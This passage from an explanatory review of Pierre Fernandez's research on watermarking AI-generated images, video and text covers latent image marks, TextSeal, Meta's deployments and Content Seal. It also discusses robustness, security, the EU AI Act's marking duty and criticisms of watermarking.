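| Pixels, separate embedder | 97.8% | 97.3% | 10.84 |
| Latent, separate embedder | 95.2% | 84.3% | 11.42 |
| Inside the diffusion model | 94.8% | 83.4% | 10.90 |
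| Inside the decoder | 96.8% | 91.3% | 11.48 |

The separate latent embedder took 3 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 63 for the pixel version, hence the paper's figure of a 20-fold speedup. On a second generator, which builds pictures from tokens and compresses them less, the speedup was only 2.4-fold. After distillation, marking takes no extra time on either generator. Rebuffi and colleagues claimed "better imperceptibility and a 20× speedup" in the abstract they posted on Meta's site in December 2025. In the January 2026 version, they claim similar imperceptibility and a speedup of "up to" 20×, which fits the results better.

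More importantly, a latent mark is much easier to build into a model. When the decoder was trained only to imitate pictures with a pixel mark, the extractor did no better than chance. Training the decoder directly to produce readable bits raised the share of bits read correctly to 93%, but FID worsened to 17.1. Pixel marks are probably harder to build in because they consist of very fine detail that the decoder cannot reproduce.

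Where to put the mark depends on what users are likely to change. A mark in the generator survives a change of decoder but can weaken when someone fine-tunes the generator. Putting the mark in the decoder avoids that problem, but the mark is lost if someone swaps in an unmarked decoder. The team wanted a mark that users of an open model could not disable, but Rebuffi and colleagues acknowledge that it can still be removed.

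### TextSeal

For text, the team returned to Gumbel-max sampling, which had given the best balance of quality and detectability in their December 2025 comparison of methods. Its drawback is that the same prompt always produces the same random numbers, and therefore the same answer, and a model can get stuck in a loop.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, restore some variety with a second key. Before each token, the program picks the first key with probability $1-\alpha$ and the second with probability $\alpha$, normally 10%. The detector cannot know which key the program used, so it scores each token under both and combines the results:

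$$s_t = -(1-\alpha)\ln\!\big(1-r_t^{(1)}\big) - \alpha\ln\!\big(1-r_t^{(2)}\big)$$

where $r_t^{(1)}$ and $r_t^{(2)}$ are the token's random numbers under the two keys. More frequent use of the second key makes the answers more varied and the mark harder to detect.

The detector also uses a small language model to estimate how much choice there was at each position, and gives more weight to tokens where there was more. This weighting lowered the median p-value from about $10^{-5}$ to about $10^{-6}$, but detection took about 16 times longer per token.

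To find marked passages in a longer document, the detector tests overlapping stretches of various lengths and corrects the p-value for the number of tests. It found 400 marked tokens in a 12,000-token document with a p-value below $10^{-4}$, whereas a test of the whole document gave no significant result once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. The search became unreliable when the same 400 tokens were split into five fragments.

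To check whether readers notice the mark, the researchers collected 6,000 pairs of answers in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which answer was marked. The result was a tie in 79% of pairs; the marked answer won 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times. In a statistical test, any difference in preference was below five percentage points overall and in every language except Arabic, which narrowly missed the threshold. On the same sets of questions, the detector found only 63% of marked answers at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The answers averaged about 150 tokens, so a platform would probably miss many short texts.

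Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks hardly changed. Programming scores fell by a little over two points. Sander and colleagues attribute the drop to missing import lines and consider it within the normal variation between runs.

They also report that TextSeal is easier to detect than SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, at the same level of variety. For SynthID they used a standard statistical test instead of its trained detector, which doesn't offer a controlled false positive rate. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how TextSeal compares with the trained detector.

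The last experiment extends the radioactivity work to reasoning models. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote watermarked solutions to mathematics problems, and the team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,352 solutions that passed their quality checks. The smaller model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 64.5% to 79.9%. The test for the inherited watermark gave a p-value of about $10^{-110}$ with the best of eight ways of weighting tokens, and about $10^{-84}$ without weighting.

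The test used both the smaller model's weights and the solutions it was trained on, which was the most favourable case in the earlier study. It does not show how well TextSeal would work if the model could be accessed only through prompts.

### Watermarks in Meta's products

Fernandez began working on Meta products during his doctorate. According to his CV, he developed the watermarks for Meta's image generator Imagine, which then had 100,000 daily users, and for two audio systems, the speech translator Seamless and the audio generator Audiobox. He links Audiobox to automatic dubbing on Instagram. Since 2024, according to the CV, Meta has also used the team's research and models in its video generator Movie Gen, in Facebook videos and in the Instagram feed. Some of these uses do not involve AI-generated content. Fernandez reports that automating copy detection, the subject of his second paper,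 saves Meta $1.4 million a year.

Meta described the video system in an engineering post in November 2025. The company uses invisible marks to detect AI-generated videos, work out who posted a video first and identify the camera or software that made it. The post mentions Video Seal as an example of the state of the art but does not name Fernandez.

It does show how much work remained after the research. The engineers had planned to run the embedder on graphics processors, but the ones available could not encode video and had to pass every frame back to the main processor. After adjustments, ordinary processors came within 5% of the graphics processors' speed and were cheaper to run at scale. The first version also made videos harder to compress, so viewers needed about 20% more bandwidth for the same quality. The engineers greatly reduced this increase by choosing which frames to mark. Some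 videos that scored well on standard quality measures still had visible flaws, so the engineers had to ask people to inspect the results. Pixel Seal, published a month later, addresses the same mismatch between quality scores and what people see.

### Content Seal

In July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that puts an invisible mark called Content Seal in every picture. It also previewed a web page where people can check an image for the mark. According to Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*, this version of the technology is proprietary, and Meta said it had previously released open-source versions. Meta was probably referring to Meta Seal. No known public source names Fernandez as an author of Content Seal, so his part in it, if any, is unclear.

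The system covers only images that people make or edit with Muse Image, though NoypiGeeks reported that Meta plans to mark AI-generated videos too. Google has its own family of watermarks, SynthID. A detector can read only the marks it was built for, so someone with a picture of unknown origin may have to try several companies' tools. The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* argues that Meta should have adopted SynthID, and describes Content Seal as apparently less accessible and less reliable.

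C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of a file's origin, offers one way to connect such systems. In September 2026, its list of approved identifiers included 44 watermarks, which software can use to recover a record that was removed when a file was uploaded. It is unclear whether Content Seal works with C2PA in this way.

Meta had said that the watermark stays in place "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Vyas and Davis (2026) tested this claim for Reuters on 40 Muse Image pictures in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*. The detector verified all the originals but missed 22 of them (55%) after the journalists cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size. Because the sample was small, the true miss rate for similar crops could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was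 a preview and that the mark should survive common edits, but that heavy cropping might destroy the signal.

Results for Pixel Seal suggest that a watermark can survive crops of this size. In the October benchmark, an average of 83% of its 256 bits were still correct when only a quarter of the picture remained, well above the 65% needed for a false positive rate of one in a million. The two tests used different pictures and crops, and Meta has not published Content Seal's detection threshold. If Meta set a much stricter threshold to avoid false accusations, the detector could reject cropped pictures even when much of the mark was still readable.

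## His public arguments about watermarking and the objections

Fernandez set out his general case for watermarking in 2024 in *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, a position paper written with Level and Furon for a workshop on generative AI and law. They call watermarking "inevitable" because of its advantages over other ways of tracing content. Failures like those Reuters found were not Fernandez's main concern. The three write that robustness, which many people regard as the main technical problem, "is not truly problematic". They want researchers and regulators to work on how people should use and trust a detector's result, and on how companies' systems can work together.

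A technology isn't inevitable just because it is better than the alternatives, since a company could also choose to mark nothing. But the prediction has held up fairly well for large companies. In his June 2026 talk at CVPR, Fernandez pointed to companies other than Meta that use invisible watermarks in production, and European law now requires some form of marking.

### Watermarks and the alternatives

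Fernandez began the talk with the alternatives to watermarking. Passive detection, which relies on classifiers, is hard and in his view will get harder. Metadata is easy to strip. A company could also save a fingerprint, like the vectors used in copy detection, of everything it generates and compare each upload with the collection, but Fernandez thinks storing every fingerprint scales badly. Detecting a watermark requires only the extractor and the expected message.

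In the last chapter of his thesis, Fernandez compares watermarking with fingerprinting and with forensic classification. After a crop that kept half the picture, watermarking identified about eight times as many images as fingerprinting. That figure overstates watermarking's general advantage, because it comes from the active indexing experiments, which used a deliberately crude index. On cropped, resized and compressed images, a watermark detector caught as many generated pictures as a forensic classifier, with a false positive rate 10 million times lower.

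His better argument is that a platform that wants to avoid false accusations can calculate the false positive rate of a well-designed watermark, a guarantee that classifiers and fingerprints don't offer.

Fernandez also notes that platforms can combine evidence from several posts by the same account. Suppose a detector reads 154 of 256 bits correctly, about 60%, in a badly damaged picture. By the coin-toss formula, an unmarked picture would match at least that many about seven times in 10,000, which is too often for a platform to act on. Five such pictures with the same expected message give 770 matches out of 1,280, and unmarked pictures would reach that total by chance only about twice in ten trillion. As with a single picture, a biased extractor could make the evidence look stronger than it is.

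### Why companies mark images after generation

In *A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content* (2025), Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues sort watermarks by where a company adds them. Pixel Seal is a post-hoc method, and Stable Signature, which changes the model's weights, is an in-model one. Out-of-model methods, such as Gumbel-max sampling for text, work during generation but leave the model unchanged. They conclude that no method is best for every purpose. This is consistent with the 2024 paper, which ranked watermarking above other techniques but did not rank watermarks against one another.

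Companies use post-hoc marks almost everywhere except in text. Fernandez explained why with the example of Tree-Ring, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2023. It hides a ring-shaped pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts a picture. The pattern changes the whole composition rather than only fine pixel detail, which makes the mark harder to remove. Users don't notice the change because they never see the picture the model would have made without it. To find the mark, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards and looks for the rings in the noise it recovers.

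Fernandez imagines Meta adopting this method. The watermarking team would first have to persuade the people who build the generator to accept changes to its sampling, which they dislike. Detection would take about 10 seconds per image, which he considers impossible at the scale of Facebook and Instagram. The thesis cites an estimate that people shared 3.2 billion images online every day in 2020. Checking that many at 10 seconds each would keep about 370,000 processors busy around the clock.

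When Meta updates its generator, pictures from the old one are still in circulation, so the detector has to reverse both models, which doubles the computation. Meta also makes devices that take photographs. Photographs have no generator to modify, so the company would need a post-hoc system anyway.

Tree-Ring is an extreme case of slow detection. Stable Signature and DistSeal also mark images during generation, but their extractors read the mark directly from the finished image. The organisational problem still applies to them, because a team can add the mark only at the end of a generator's development.

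Fernandez had been more hopeful in January 2025, when his thesis called marks like Tree-Ring's a "highly promising research direction". His production work probably explains the change in emphasis. On his closing slide, he still describes generation-time marks as more secure against deliberate removal, and post-hoc marks as "much much more flexible". Two of the problems he wants researchers to solve come from this need for flexibility. One is how to train a single extractor that reads marks from several embedders, such as a small one in a camera and a larger one on a server. The other is how to improve an embedder without replacing the extractor.

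### Robustness and security

Fernandez distinguishes a watermark's robustness from its security, which means that unauthorised people cannot read, remove or write the hidden message. He takes the distinction from a 2005 paper by Cayre and colleagues, and he stressed in the talk that a mark can have one property without the other.

A watermark's security depends largely on what an attacker knows. Someone who has the extractor can privately test changes until the mark disappears, or until it appears in an authentic photograph. Fernandez calls such attacks "extremely easy". Without that knowledge, attacks are hard but not impossible, and an attacker without access to a detector can't tell whether an attempt has worked. He suggests in his thesis that forgery may be a bigger problem than removal, though forgery is considerably harder without the embedder or extractor.

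In the thesis he also explains why he tolerates some successful attacks. Criminal organisations and hostile states can train generators that add no mark, so no watermark will stop them. He wants to dissuade "99% of the population" by making removal difficult and deliberate, and perhaps illegal. He borrows Hollywood's motto for copy protection, "keep honest people honest". In its guide *Detecting AI fingerprints*, the American think tank Brookings similarly expects watermarks to be of limited use when the stakes are high.

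This is a sensible aim, but it fits poorly with some of the dangers Fernandez uses to motivate the research. People who run scams or influence campaigns have a strong reason to avoid tools that watermark their output. The 99% figure is a goal, and he gives no measurement to support it. One skilled person can publish a removal tool that many unskilled people then use, so the share of people able to remove a mark can grow quickly.

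Cooperation between companies makes the security problem worse. To recognise a picture from another company's generator, Meta needs that company's extractor or access to a service that runs it. Each extra copy of an extractor could leak. An online service keeps the weights secret, but attackers can use its answers to guide their attacks. In the talk, Fernandez asked how best to protect such a service and whether a safe open-source extractor is "even possible".

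In the thesis, he also objects to keeping detection private because the company that owns the generator is then "both judge and jury". He would prefer trusted and unbiased organisations to manage detection but does not say which ones, or who should govern them.

Cryptography may let people detect a watermark without helping them remove it. In asymmetric watermarking, anyone with the detector can find the mark, but only the holder of a private key can add or remove it. Furon was already working on this in 1999. In zero-knowledge detection, an owner proves that a mark is present without revealing information that would help someone remove it. Fernandez would like more research on both, but found the existing methods "too computationally expensive and very mathy" for wide adoption.

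Some companies have begun to cooperate anyway. Adobe and Digimarc, a watermarking company, demonstrated a browser extension that reads both companies' watermarks and retrieves the matching C2PA records, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies Google works with to promote trust across platforms. She does not mention Meta, whose Content Seal detector reads only Meta's own watermarks.

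Recent evidence also makes it harder to treat attacks as minor. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) found that, in a realistic scenario, classic watermarks were more secure than modern ones and still robust.

In his 2026 talk, Fernandez mostly refines his 2024 claim, but he makes one concession. If "robustness" means survival under ordinary processing, he can still say that it is not the main problem, although the Reuters test shows that a product can fall short there. But he seems to have used the word more broadly, since he refers to "robustness to adversarial attacks" when making the same argument in his thesis. In that broader sense, the 2024 sentence was too dismissive. He had already listed security as an open problem in the thesis, and in the talk he connects it to interoperability. Companies can't easily read each other's marks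 until they find a safe way to share detection, so interoperability, the problem he ranked first, depends partly on security, which he had played down.

### The European duty and his public roles

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that the content is artificial. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, the marking must be both robust and interoperable, as well as effective and reliable, as far as is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply.

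In his slides, Fernandez summarises the Act as "compulsory watermarking", but Article 50(2) does not require a particular technique. The more specific code of practice is voluntary. Companies that sign it are expected to combine several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, as Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains. About 190 companies and organisations, including Meta, had signed by the end of July. The Commission says that signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but under the amending regulation such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance.

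According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, no technique yet meets all four legal criteria. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for text and describes interoperability in that field as "largely untheorised". Both sources support the priority that Fernandez and his co-authors gave to interoperability in 2024.

In his CV, Fernandez describes himself as a technical adviser for this code, but he does not say whether he advised the Commission, the independent experts who drafted the text, or Meta's representatives. The Commission does not mention a post with that title in its description of the process, though developers of marking and detection techniques took part and he may have been one of them. The extent of his influence is unknown. Meta, his employer, has an interest in what the code requires.

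Fernandez lists himself as a co-organiser of the first Workshop on GenAI Watermarking, held alongside ICLR in 2025. His team presented its taxonomy there. Other contributions included *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (Cao, 2025), which surveys methods for text, images and audio. He also organised a special session on generative models at IH&MMSec, the information-hiding workshop that published Gesny and Giboulot's comparison.

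### Objections and his replies

Fernandez agrees with much of the criticism of how companies use watermarks. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, warn that a company can add a mark to satisfy regulators without providing effective oversight, because it has little incentive to build a system that others can audit. In his thesis, Fernandez gives the example of Suno, a music generator that watermarked its songs although no platform checked for the marks. He asks regulators, model providers and platforms to agree on common standards, but the incentive problem remains, because Meta can sign a code that calls for cooperation and still benefit from keeping its extractor secret.

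A detected watermark can also mislead people about authorship. It shows that a tool produced or altered a file, but gives little indication of how much of the work was the user's own. A lightly retouched photograph may carry the same mark as a fully generated scene. Participants in drafting the EU code discussed this problem of degrees of AI involvement, according to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025).

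Fernandez's work partly addresses this objection. AudioSeal and Watermark Anything can show which part of a file carries a mark, so a detector doesn't have to label the whole file as artificial. In his thesis, he also proposes watermarking training data to help credit the people who supplied it. Neither method can divide credit between a user and a tool, and he doesn't propose a way to do so in the thesis or the talk.

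Labels may also make unlabelled content seem more trustworthy than it is. Fernandez raises this objection himself and calls it a "rebound effect". If a platform labels the AI images it detects, people may trust the rest, including images from unknown generators and real photographs presented in a false context. He does not estimate the size of the effect. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026), a statement by Meta's head of public policy in Europe, raises the related worry that too many kinds of label will overwhelm people.

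*On-Device Watermarking*, a position paper, proposes marking trustworthy content in the camera instead of marking AI output. Fernandez's idea of using one extractor for cameras and generators would allow both. But a mark of authenticity gives attackers more reason to forge marks than to remove them, and he considers forgery potentially more serious. Cameras already in use would also keep producing unmarked photographs, so a missing mark would still not establish whether an image is authentic.

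He has given less attention to privacy than to any other objection. Brookings lists it among the practical problems of watermarking. A payload long enough to identify a customer can help a company trace fraud, but it can also expose someone who publishes a satirical picture anonymously. Stable Signature and his text watermarks can distinguish between users, and marks in cameras could extend such tracing to real photographs. He does not address this risk in the thesis's closing discussion or the 2026 slides. His methods do allow a more private design, because a company can use the same message for every user, as when AudioSeal identifies only the version of the speech model. The mark would then show where the content came from but not who made it, and the company could no longer trace misuse to a particular account.
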